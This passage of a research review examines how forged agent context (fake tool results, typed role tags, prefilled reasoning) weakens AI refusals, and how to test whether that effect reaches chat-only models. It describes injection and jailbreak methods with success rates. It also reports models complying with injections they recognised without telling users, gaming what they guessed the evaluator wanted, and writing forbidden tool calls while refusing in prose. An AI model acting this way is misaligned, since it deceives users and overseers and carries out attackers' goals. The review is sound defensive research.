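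Gupta and colleagues found that adding tools lowered the refusal score in four of their five models, with no clear change in Llama 3.1 70B. In all five, unsafe calls tended to have lower scores than other outcomes, and the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. If tool descriptions lead to unsafe calls by weakening the refusal signal, restoring the signal should prevent those calls.

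To test for a cause, researchers ran harmful prompts with tools and changed only the refusal score at one layer, resetting it to its value on the matching plain-chat prompt. When this eliminated an unsafe call, the model either made a safe call instead or made no call.

| | Prompts with an unsafe call (%) | Unsafe calls prevented (%) | By a safe call (%) | By no call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 13 | 3 | 9 |
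| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Command R 7B | 12 | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 90 | 3 | 87 |

Restoring the score prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. The high figure for Gemma comes from only about 39 unsafe calls. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The refusal score therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

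The score may be a poor measure of refusal in some of these models, so the rest of the effect could still involve refusal. When Gupta and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Qwen and Gemma in plain chat, the models refused more. Removing it from Qwen when the prompt described tools cut the rate of unsafe calls from 46% to 23.5%. If the direction simply controlled refusal, removing it should have reduced refusals and increased unsafe calls. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves the model's behaviour on harmless prompts largely intact.

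Pan and colleagues' steering had a larger effect, perhaps because it changed more. The difference between JSON and plain text includes every change the format makes inside the model, and only part of that difference lies along the refusal direction. The models also differed in size. Pan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, while Gupta and colleagues tested the 70B version and found no clear drop in its refusal score.

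Rodríguez and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. When the prompt included tools, they could still read a request's harmfulness from the activations, so the models had not lost that information. But at the same internal level of harmfulness, the models refused less often with tools than in plain chat. If their explanation is right, tools raise the level of harm at which the models refuse, and restoring a single score would undo only part of that change.

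### What a tool specification could do in a chat-only model

A model writes its first tool call before any software has executed anything, so whether the software exists doesn't affect that call. If a developer sends a model genuine tool specifications through the API and then ignores its calls, the model is chat-only, but its first reply should be the same as an agent's. Gupta and colleagues tested this situation, since nothing executed their models' calls. A chat-only model given genuine specifications is therefore likely to write unsafe calls for some requests it refuses in plain chat.

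Someone using an ordinary chat window can't send specifications that way and would have to type the JSON into a message. It is unknown whether typed specifications have the same effect as genuine ones. Pan and colleagues' results give some reason to think they might, because the JSON format mattered more than its meaning. But the researchers used each model's own template for tools and added the specifications to a prompt that already had a role description and tool-use instructions, so the models may respond to that whole arrangement rather than to JSON wherever it appears.

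A model can sometimes be led to call a function that exists only in the user's message. As described earlier, Czapla got Claude Opus 4.6 to do this, but the model already had one real tool and the request was harmless. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that a user might also need to type instructions for formatting a call, since Qwen3-8B almost never called a tool without them.

An experiment could settle this by giving a model the same harmful requests with the tool specifications in the native template, as JSON in the user's message, or as plain text in the user's message. If the typed JSON lowered refusals and the plain text did not, the JSON format would be enough to weaken refusals, even outside the native template. The nonsense version would show whether the typed tools need to make sense. Pan and colleagues built a defence on the same idea, called SafeKeep, which judges requests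 using plain-text specifications.

It is also unclear whether written answers change in the same way as tool calls. Most of the evidence comes from counting tool calls, but someone seeking forbidden information from a chat-only model usually wants an answer in prose. The eight harmful plans in Chiang and colleagues' experiment are still the clearest sign that prose refusals can weaken. But the eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refused about as often as usual when an agent-style system prompt described no tools. Rodríguez and colleagues did not measure whether written answers became less safe when the prompt described tools.

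Some models refuse in prose but write the forbidden call in the same reply. In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, Gemma 3 27B told a user that it could not quietly pull a patient's full record without an access request, then wrote a call for the record using an invented patient number. If tool specifications typed into a prompt affected only tool calls, the user of a chat-only model would still get the usual refusal, plus a tool call that nothing executes.

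## How transfer from agents to chat models is tested

A context transfers from agents to chat models if it makes an agent comply more often with requests, and also makes the same model comply more often when it arrives as plain text in a chat without tools. Let $A_1$ and $A_0$ be the agent's compliance rates with and without the context, and $C_1$ and $C_0$ the corresponding rates in chat. Transfer then requires two differences:

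$$A_1 - A_0 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad C_1 - C_0 > 0$$

A text that works in chat but not in an agent is an ordinary jailbreak. Comparing $A_1$ with $C_1$ shows which setting is more dangerous, but not whether an effect transferred. A model might comply 40% of the time in both settings even if the context did not change how often the agent complied.

A test of transfer has to use the same model, requests and scoring rule in the agent and chat settings. The scoring rule is the hardest to keep constant, because agent studies usually count tool calls, while chat studies judge written answers. One solution is to request a piece of text, such as a letter, that the tester can look for in either a chat reply or the body field of an agent's email call.

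### The conditions a test needs

Researchers send the request alone to measure how often the model refuses it. They also send it with neutral text of the same length as the fake context, as Pan and colleagues did when they padded their chat prompts. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes a similar method for agents, with padding added to AgentHarm tasks. That study used the easiest version of the tasks so that a model's failure to complete them would not be mistaken for an effect of the padding.

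A third version keeps the statements in the fake context but removes everything that marks them as agent output, such as role labels, function names and braces. In the Oslo example, the imitation tool result becomes an ordinary sentence, such as "A weather service reported four degrees and rain." The wording should otherwise stay the same, because rewriting it more freely could also change the tone or make the text less persuasive. The fourth version is the complete fake agent context.

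The last condition is the working agent. The tester has to run it both with and without the context to separate the context's effect from that of the tool specifications.

Few studies include even the simplest of these controls. According to *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), which studies how unneeded tools affect a model's answers, existing benchmarks in its area lack a matched condition without tools. Rodríguez and colleagues come closest to the full design. They kept each request the same while adding an agent-style prompt and then tools, but their five conditions include neither neutral padding nor a typed transcript.

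### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester has 200 requests that a model usually refuses, and a fake context in which an assistant has already looked up some information and started the task. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Setting | Complied (of 200) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Plain chat | 10 | 5% |
| With neutral text of the same length | Plain chat | 16 | 8% |
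| With the context, markers removed | Plain chat | 44 | 22% |
| With the full fake agent context | Plain chat | 60 | 30% |
| Without the context | Working agent | 50 | 25% |
| With the context | Working agent | 110 | 55% |

The context transfers, because it adds 30 points in the agent and 25 in chat. The chat controls divide those 25 points into three parts:

$$\underbrace{30-5}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(8-5)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(22-8)}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{(30-22)}_{\text{agent format}}$$

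Of the 25-point difference between the plain request and the full fake context, length accounts for 3 points, the content of the text for 14, and the agent format for 8. A tester who had run only those two prompts might have attributed the whole difference to the format.

The 8-point effect of the format is also the hardest to establish. If the tester treats the two conditions as separate samples, the difference between 60 successes out of 200 with the markers and 44 out of 200 without them could plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). But both conditions use the same requests, so the tester can compare the two versions of each request. Suppose 36 requests succeeded in both versions, 24 only with the markers and 8 only without them. If the markers made no difference, the 32 requests with different outcomes should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 24 to 8 would be unlikely (p ≈ 0.007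 by an exact McNemar test on these 32 requests).

### Agents that already read synthetic transcripts

Many agent benchmarks use invented tool results, so the working-agent condition is closer to fake context than it sounds. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built an early example, *InjecAgent*, whose 1,054 test cases combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. They wrote the tool calls and results in advance, with help from GPT-4, and put an attacker's instruction inside each result. Each test starts as if the agent had already made the right call, so the model reads about a call it never made and a result that no service returned. In attacks that steal data, GPT-4 also generates a fake result for the next call.

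In tests of attacks that need only one harmful action, the "agent" is a chat-only model given tool descriptions. No software executes its tool calls, and the test ends when it writes the harmful one.

InjecAgent also made an early comparison of transcript formats. Some models wrote their thoughts and actions as labelled lines of ordinary text, while others used built-in function calling. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 23.6% of the time with the text format and 6.6% with function calling. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 23.7% and 3.8%. Models might be easier to redirect when the transcript is ordinary text, but the prompts also differed, and these models are now old.

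Zhan and colleagues report success rates over all replies, but their main rates leave out invalid replies, including those in which the model called the user's tool again. A transfer test should count these repeated calls separately, since a model might make them if it did not treat the invented history as real.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has a working loop but uses imitation tools. Its 104 functions have no effect outside the test. For example, one search function checks the query for a keyword and returns a fixed list of made-up sites. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as proxies for harm because the synthetic tools make them easier and less realistic.

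They also tried forcing the models to make a tool call, an option some APIs offer. They suggest that this can work like a prefill, because a reply that already contains the start of a tool call looks as if the model has agreed. Refusals fell from 83.7% to 63.3% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 48.9% to 40.5% on GPT-4o, but barely changed on Claude 3 Opus. One piece of agent format could therefore lower refusals in some 2024 models running as working agents, but a user typing into a chat window can't force a tool call this way.

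Executing the tools may not change the refusal rate much. Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusals in a single exchange, where they checked only which tool call the model wrote, with refusals in a full run using AgentHarm's tools. Across eight models, the two rates differed by an average of 6 percentage points, and neither was consistently higher. Llama 3.1 8B had a much larger gap, refusing 7.5% of requests in the single exchange and 31.6% in the full run. The prompts and tool specifications also differed between the two setups, so this is only a rough check.

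*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compares simulated and real tools more directly. Four OpenAI models performed the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. This 2.2-point difference was within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance for treating the two as equivalent.

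GPT-4.1 did not meet that standard by itself, with rates of 23.8% and 15.0%. But across all four models, the paired runs differed in 33 cases, and in 23 of those the model had made a different choice about calling a tool before any tool ran. Most of the differences therefore look like ordinary variation between runs. The pilot supports using simulated tools to study fabricated tool use, but it didn't measure compliance with harmful requests.

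In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task material in a single chat prompt and in a working agent. Grok 4.1 had an average failure rate of 96.7% in the chat prompt and 74.3% in the agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 87.7% in the chat prompt and 91.7% in the agent.

Invented tool results can influence a model, but most agent benchmarks present them in the format the model expects for tool results. A test of transfer to chat-only models has to put the same text in a single user message, which can change how the model interprets it.

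### When the model reads the transcript as a document

The models in Fisher's study seemed more resistant to transcripts pasted in by hand, probably because they treated the text as a document rather than as a conversation they were part of.

A model's reply can show whether it treats the fake transcript as its own history or as a document. A model that reads it as a document may summarise it, or warn the user about a suspicious line in "the log you pasted". A harmless follow-up question makes the difference easier to see. For example, after a transcript in which an agent checks the weather in Oslo, the user could ask whether to take an umbrella. A model that treats the transcript as its own history might answer that it has just checked the weather, while one that reads it as a document would refer to what the transcript reports.

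The best control is to send the same transcript both under genuine role tags and inside a single user message. If it raises compliance only under the tags, the context works but doesn't transfer when placed inside a user message. This result applies to ordinary chat, where the user can't add role tags. It doesn't show that the same model is safe as an agent, or that every other way of presenting the transcript would fail.

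### What the scorer counts

Fisher's first scorer counted any reply containing the code word as compliance. Some models quoted the code word while explaining their refusal, so the scorer ranked them as the most compromised. Fisher had saved every raw reply and could correct the scores without repeating the trials. A tester can catch this error early by running the scorer on known refusals that quote the code word and by reading a sample of the replies it counts as successes.

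A poor scorer can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In another experiment, Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, and compared 1,085 such runs with unaltered runs of the same tasks. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% according to a program that checked each run against the correct tool results. But it fell by 3.2 points according to a simple text-matching scorer, because an answer about the wrong city could still contain the expected words.

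Human scorers can make similar mistakes. Three annotators agreed closely with one another on a sample of Gurram's runs, but they had only the task descriptions to go on, without the correct answers. Their majority verdict differed from the checking program's in 18 cases. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these, and the other two were unclear.

Scorers can also count a reply as a refusal when the model has only said that it has no tools. AgentHarm tasks ask for actions, so a model in plain chat may reply this way. Rodríguez and colleagues counted these replies separately from refusals on safety grounds. On the harmless versions of the tasks, Gemma 4 12B gave a lack of tools as its only reason for not doing the task 44.5% of the time in plain chat. This fell to 4.9% with a system prompt that said it had tools but described none. Counting every such reply as a refusal would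 show a large drop in refusals that had nothing to do with safety. A fake tool transcript could have the same effect, because it also suggests that the model has tools.

Empty tool results cause a related problem. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes agents that get no data from a broken tool and then cite a nonexistent privacy or policy rule as the reason. An imitation transcript with an empty result might produce the same kind of false refusal. Testers can detect both errors by adding the same context to harmless requests. If the model also declines those, the context may be confusing it or making the task look impossible, whatever reason the model gives.

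The tester must also decide how to score a task that the working agent starts and then abandons. In *When Refusals Fail*, a model that refused midway counted as refusing but could still earn partial credit for the steps it completed. WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, separates partial progress from completion, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes. A transfer test needs the same distinction in chat, where a model may write half of a forbidden letter before it stops.

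### Models that guess the purpose of the test

A nonsense code word is easy to score, but it also signals to the model that it is being tested. In Fisher's trials, Qwen 3.5 identified the instruction as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 cases. It never told the user, and it complied 39 times. Its reasoning in one trial included the line "If I output the weather, I fail the eval." When Fisher pasted the same instruction in by hand, the model guessed that it would pass the test by refusing, and it refused.

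In those 62 cases, Qwen 3.5 evidently hadn't mistaken the instruction for a legitimate one, and its compliance partly reflected its guess about what the tester wanted. This error can raise or lower the measured compliance rate, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. It could also affect some conditions more than others, because a typed tool transcript probably looks more like a test than a plain request does.

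Fisher recommends replacing the code word with a goal that makes sense in the scenario. For the Oslo question, the imitation result could include an instruction to recommend a particular brand of umbrella. If the model's reasoning is visible, the tester should also count how often the model mentions a test and compare the counts across conditions. If the fake context raises both suspicion and compliance, the result doesn't show that the model mistook the fake context for real context.

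### Low tool use that looks like safety

An agent that rarely calls tools will rarely make an unsafe call, as with Command R in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Across the study's five models, the share of harmful requests that led to any tool call ranged from 11% to 59%. When the models did call a tool, the call was unsafe 73–100% of the time.

In a more extreme case from Gurram's first analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. It often wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the agent software accepted the answer without running the call. The model appeared to reject 95% of the altered tool arguments because there was usually no executed call to alter.

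In a transfer test, this fault would keep the agent's compliance low with and without the context, so the context would seem to work only in chat. Harmless tasks serve as the control, because if an agent doesn't use its tools for those, its results on harmful ones don't show much. The tester should also report how often the model calls tools and what share of those calls is unsafe.

The software interface can change these figures even for the same model. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs when it had to write them as ordinary text and in 93.5% when it used native function calling.

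### Few trials and a single wording

Fisher's study ran only six trials per condition. If none of six trials succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still extends up to 46%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%, a tester would need about 290 requests per condition if each condition used different requests. Testing the same requests in both conditions usually reduces that number.

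AgentHarm's comparison of agent and chat requests is also less precise than it looks. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their tasks so that a chat-only model could answer them in text. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent versions and 72.7% of the chat versions. Three Claude models also refused more often in chat, each by about 7 points. The text mentions 76 tasks, but the percentages fit a sample of 44, in which a 7-point gap is a net difference of three tasks. The consistent direction is some evidence of a real gap, but none of the Claude results is convincing on its own.

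Repeating a trial helps separate an effect from random variation, even at the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o mini at that setting received different scores on about 15% of tasks. A study still needs many different requests, however often it repeats each one. Gupta and colleagues allowed for the overlap between related requests by treating their 384 harmful requests as 128 groups when calculating confidence intervals. Some of the resulting intervals for conditioned divergence extended up to 9 points either side of the estimate.

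Varying the wording matters just as much. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B called a tool on graph problems varied by 99 percentage points depending on the prompt's wording. Replacing the different output-format instructions at the end of each wording with one shared sentence eliminated this variation, but increased it from 10 points to 21 for Qwen3-8B. A tester who used only one wording could easily mistake an effect of its last sentence for an effect of the tools. Rodríguez and colleagues used three wordings of the instruction in each condition and sampled eight replies to each, which is a reasonable minimum for a test of fake agent context.

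## Whether models can tell fake context from their own

As the "heron" example showed, compliance alone doesn't reveal whether a model mistook the source of a text or recognized the fake and complied anyway. Ye and colleagues point out that refusals are ambiguous too. An agent might ignore a command in a web page because it recognizes the text as web content, which has no authority, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. In the second case, a less familiar attack could still succeed.

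To find out whether a model was deceived, researchers need a second measurement, such as asking the model who wrote the text or reading its reasoning.

### Altering the model's own turn

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of their turn. They used the API, in chats without tools, and put the altered text under the genuine assistant tag.

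They used trivial preference questions, such as a choice between indie games and blockbusters, because a model that rejects a harmful prefill may only be refusing the content, whereas it has no reason to refuse a remark about games. For each model, they started with 1,527 questions and kept those where it made the same choice in all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

To alter the text, Wang and colleagues either began a passage of reasoning and cut it off mid-sentence, wrote roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or invented a complete earlier reply and had the user ask for a final choice. They wrote the text to argue either for or against the model's usual preference.

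They then measured detection and resistance separately. To measure detection, they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. To measure resistance, they had another model judge whether the final answer departed from the position in the altered text.

On altered reasoning that argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. This is the average of the share of altered replies it flagged and the share of unaltered replies it accepted as its own:

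$$\frac{35.2\% + 100\%}{2} = 67.6\%$$

The model raised no false alarms, but it missed almost two thirds of the alterations. It flagged altered answer openings about as often, but flagged invented earlier replies only 9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models flagged almost nothing.

Detection depended heavily on how the model was asked. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the altered reasoning. It did much better when it could reason before answering, and its accuracy fell in every condition when the prompt didn't mention prefill attacks. It may notice much less in an ordinary conversation, where no one tells it to look for changes.

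### Style for detection, preference for resistance

A model that detected an alteration was not much more likely to resist it. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. Claude Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Altered text | Flagged it but followed it (%) | Resisted it without flagging it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 25 |
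| Start of the answer | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier reply | 4 | 28 |

To find out what detection and resistance each depend on, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the altered text while keeping its argument. The foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and by 23 for Haiku 4.5, but had almost no consistent effect on resistance. For Gemini 3 Flash, the direction of the argument affected the detection rate, but style did not.

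Closer imitation, by contrast, made altered text harder to detect. When the model that wrote the altered text could copy five samples of the target's normal answers, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to 0% for answer openings.

Resistance depended mainly on whether the text conflicted with the model's preference. In all eight models, an argument against the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32. Part of this effect comes from how resistance was measured, because a model that ignored the altered text and gave its usual answer would count as resisting only when the text argued against that answer. Making the text sound foreign barely helped the models resist it, which is a more informative result.

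The models' own explanations may be incomplete. When Opus 4.5 flagged altered reasoning and explained why, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, mostly a visible reasoning tag. Wang and colleagues added the tag because they couldn't prefill Claude's hidden reasoning and had to imitate it in the visible reply. But their examples of unaltered replies contain the same tag, and the model rarely flagged those, so the tag can't fully explain why it flagged the altered ones.

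The test most relevant to refusals used 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. The model almost never denied writing the inserted text. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the earlier text its own mistake. A model can therefore misjudge who wrote a text and still refuse to go along with it.

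### Transcripts full of tool calls

Wang and colleagues also gave models long transcripts and asked them whether they had written the assistant's turns. Some transcripts came from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs, and consisted largely of tool calls. Others were of harmless agent tasks or ordinary chats.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified authorship best on the SWE-bench transcripts and was near chance on the chats. GPT-5.2 did the reverse. If either model had a general ability to recognize its own work, its accuracy should not have depended so much on the kind of transcript.

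Some of the apparent skill came from a software fault. When the testing software reloaded saved transcripts, it added formatting tags, visible only in the raw API requests, to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were also more likely to claim a transcript if the agent had completed its task. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every transcript, including most of its own successful runs.

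In another test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts that showed an assistant misbehaving. Wang and colleagues had no control for this figure because they had no examples of the model misbehaving in the same way on its own, and it might have disowned genuine examples too.

A more controlled test used 2,772 items based on fixed conversations from two public datasets. Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original assistant turns from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80. Opus 4.6 hadn't written the original turns either, so its score may reflect only how well each turn fit the conversation. When Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue the conversations without asking about replacements, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned one.

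### How models react to their own text

A model may also react differently to its own text without reporting anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem likely:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. Llama 3.1 70B and four other chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey say that a model's entropy is generally three to four times as high on other text as on its own.

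They also placed the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or outside any chat format. Llama had the lowest entropy on its own answers in all three positions, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama, which had no chat training, showed no such gap. Among chat models, the effect was nearly absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats (the unit of entropy used here) at about 70 billion.

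The role tag mattered most early in chat training. After the first stage, OLMo-3 32B had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only in the assistant's turn. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, the effect also appeared in the user's turn. Fully trained models may therefore have lower entropy on text in their own style even under a user tag, which a forgery in a chat message would exploit.

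Part of the effect seems to come from surprise, a measure of how unlikely the model considered the latest token. Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted this relationship:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

Here $S$ is the token's surprise, $H$ is the entropy before it, and $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy after it. The constants $a$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. A token that is more surprising than expected raises entropy. In chat format $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Steering the model's activations towards high surprise also raised entropy. Apparent self-recognition may therefore be partly a response to predictable text, and a good imitation would also be predictable.

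Llama's explicit reports worked differently. In one test, the model chose a food to write about, and Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced its stored activations for the prompt with those for a prompt about haggis. The model wrongly reported that someone else had begun its answer, apparently because the answer no longer matched its stored plan. They could cause such false reports in all eight topics they tried. The reverse swap stopped the model from reporting real prefills in all five topics where it had detected them.

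These reports did not depend on the activation directions that track surprise. A model could therefore react to a passage as familiar and still report that someone else wrote it. The experiments used older open models and simple prompts without tools, so they don't show what happens when a model's own text alternates with tool results.

### Noticing an attack and following it

Qwen 3.5, in Fisher's 42-model test, is the clearest case of a model that recognized an attack and still complied. The model identified the prompt injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials, yet it complied in 39 of the 86 and never told the user. It must have complied in at least 15 trials where it had identified the injection, because there were only 24 where it hadn't.

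MiniMax-M3 noticed the injection in 81 of 87 trials, told the user about it in 32 and complied with it in five. Those five could all be among the six trials in which it didn't notice the injection, so it may never have complied after noticing. MiniMax-M3 and Qwen 3.5 were both in a chat with prewritten tool results, and Qwen 3.5 was partly guessing what the grader wanted.

A mention of the injection in a model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether the model will comply. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed runs of working agents up to the point where the agent read an injection, then reran the rest several times. In banking tasks where the reruns had mixed outcomes, the model discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it complied, but also in nearly half of the runs where it resisted.

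A model can also discuss an instruction without recognizing it as an attack. In one run, Qwen3-8B took the injected instruction for a note from the user, wavered, and then redirected a payment to the attacker. In another, it had not mentioned the injection by the halfway point of its reasoning, yet it changed a password as the attacker asked, both in that run and in all four continuations from that point.

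More reasoning doesn't reliably help models resist injections. It lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% on Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 6% to 51% on a small Nemotron model and from 62% to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, differences between situations accounted for 91% of the variation in whether Qwen3-8B complied, so the outcome was mostly settled once it had read the injection. With reasoning, that share fell to 62%.

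*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) reports a similar gap in plain chat between recognizing a conflict and acting on it. A system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when asked whether the instructions conflicted, the model was almost always right.

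*The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a related result for working agents. A dedicated detector caught every reworded injection with no false alarms, while the agent followed 31.9% of them. The detector's only task was to spot injections, so its success shows that the attacks were recognizable but doesn't show that the agent recognized them.

### Misperception or obedience

Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection works because models misperceive the source of the text. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a knowledge–action gap, in which models' hidden states contain information about the attack but the models don't reliably act on it.

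Forged reasoning can work even when its excuses are absurd. This suggests that models mistake it for their own, because a model that knew the excuses came from a user would have every reason to reject them. The success of Edelman and colleagues' fake user turns also suggests that models mistake them for real ones, since a model that recognised the fakes should have complied less often than with real requests.

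Dong and colleagues support the other explanation with evidence from eight open models running as agents. Linear probes on the models' activations could detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, with an AUROC of 0.93–0.98 on unfamiliar attacks and tasks. The signal remained strong under attacks designed to overcome the models' resistance.

But a probe can find information that the model never uses. The probe for Qwen3-8B worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the text itself. Detecting an injection also differs from identifying its author. A model could detect an unusual instruction in a tool result and still attribute it to the user.

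*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's activations can distinguish attacks from harmless questions at layers that have little effect on whether it complies. The study covered five models without tools, mostly with attacks typed into the user's message. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Replacing activations with the average from runs where the model resisted had little effect up to layer 18 of 36, but at layer 24 it stopped the model from complying in about 90% of the runs where it otherwise had.

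However, the first layers were probably detecting suspicious wording rather than the attack itself. When Wen and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking numbers, a layer-1 detector found only 13.3% of attacks, while a layer-24 detector found all of them. Replacing activations at a single token also had a much weaker effect in reasoning models and agents.

Qwen 3.5's reasoning identified the attack before the model complied, which is better evidence for obedience than any probe. Forged reasoning on gpt-oss-20b provides the strongest evidence for misperception, although the experiments haven't fully separated the effect of a text's role from its other effects. These results concern different models and attacks, so both explanations can be right.

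Kariyappa and Suh's comparison of three models supports this. They used each model's reasoning to find where it first went wrong when a user's message conflicted with the system prompt. In safety tests, Qwen3.6-35B usually identified the relevant instructions but resolved the conflict wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed less often, and when it did, it mostly reached the right decision in its reasoning but didn't follow it in its answer. In one such failure, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in a summary of its instructions.

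Sonnet's failures can't be misperception if its written reasoning reflects how it reached the answer. Qwen's failures are harder to classify because the category for wrongly resolved conflicts includes both mistaking a text's source and giving too much priority to a correctly identified source.

### Text in the assistant's turn and imitation in a user message

Wang and colleagues' detection rates don't apply directly to a forgery typed into a chat window. In their experiments, the genuine assistant tag surrounded the altered text, so a model that relied on the tag would wrongly identify the text as its own. It could detect the alteration only through style, content or a mismatch with its own plans. A forgery in a user message is inside the user tag, so a model that read the tag reliably would never mistake the text for its own.

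A model that fails to notice a prefill is not showing role confusion, because the software labeled that text as the model's. It would be showing role confusion if it treated reasoning that a user typed as its own, because it would have to disregard the user tag.

The user tag should make a typed forgery easier to recognize. However, a model may not be able to detect it the way Llama detected prefills, by comparing the answer with a plan it had formed while reading the prompt. The model reads forged reasoning in the prompt before it has finished forming that plan, so the forgery may help shape it.

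The model also has more freedom after a user message, because it can begin a fresh reply instead of being pushed to complete a prefill that stops mid-sentence. Of Wang and colleagues' three conditions, the invented earlier reply is the most similar in this respect, because the model answers a new question afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged those replies least often but still returned to its own preference in about a third of cases.

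Finally, a model that goes along with a typed transcript may be cooperating with its user, which can't be the explanation when the altered text is in the model's own turn. Mogford says that imitation works across roles and that forged tool text is a favourite technique, but gives no success rates for it.

A follow-up question could help show whether a model was fooled by a forged passage or knowingly went along with it. After the model has replied to a user message containing the passage, researchers could ask it who wrote the passage. They could then repeat the test with the same passage under the assistant tag, and with genuine replies as controls. They would need to record each reply first and ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question couldn't make the model suspicious before it decided whether to comply.

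## Defences and what they can do for a model without tools

Defences against fake agent context can work before the text reaches the model, during the model's training, or while the model handles a request. Most existing defences protect agents from instructions that third parties hide in tool results. They do less against someone who types fake agent context into a chat, because all the text arrives under a genuine user tag.

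### Removing fake role tags

Chat software normally converts typed role tags into ordinary characters. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes an early protection of this kind for applications that combine a developer's instruction with untrusted data, such as an email to classify. The software separates the instruction from the data with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side of it into another.

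The filter stops exact copies, but not text that looks similar. To test this, Chen and colleagues put a fake answer and a new instruction in the data, separated by different markers. An attack succeeded if the model followed the new instruction and printed a chosen word.

| Success rate (%) | Llama-7B, no defence | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, no defence | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
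| Exact markers | 96 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| One hash mark instead of three | 91 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| One letter changed | 85 | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| A word of similar meaning | 61 | 0 | 73 | 0 |

The filter catches only the first of these. StruQ stops the other three through the way it trains the model, so a filter alone would have left most of the weakness in place. Chang and colleagues' results with altered and borrowed role tags support the same conclusion.

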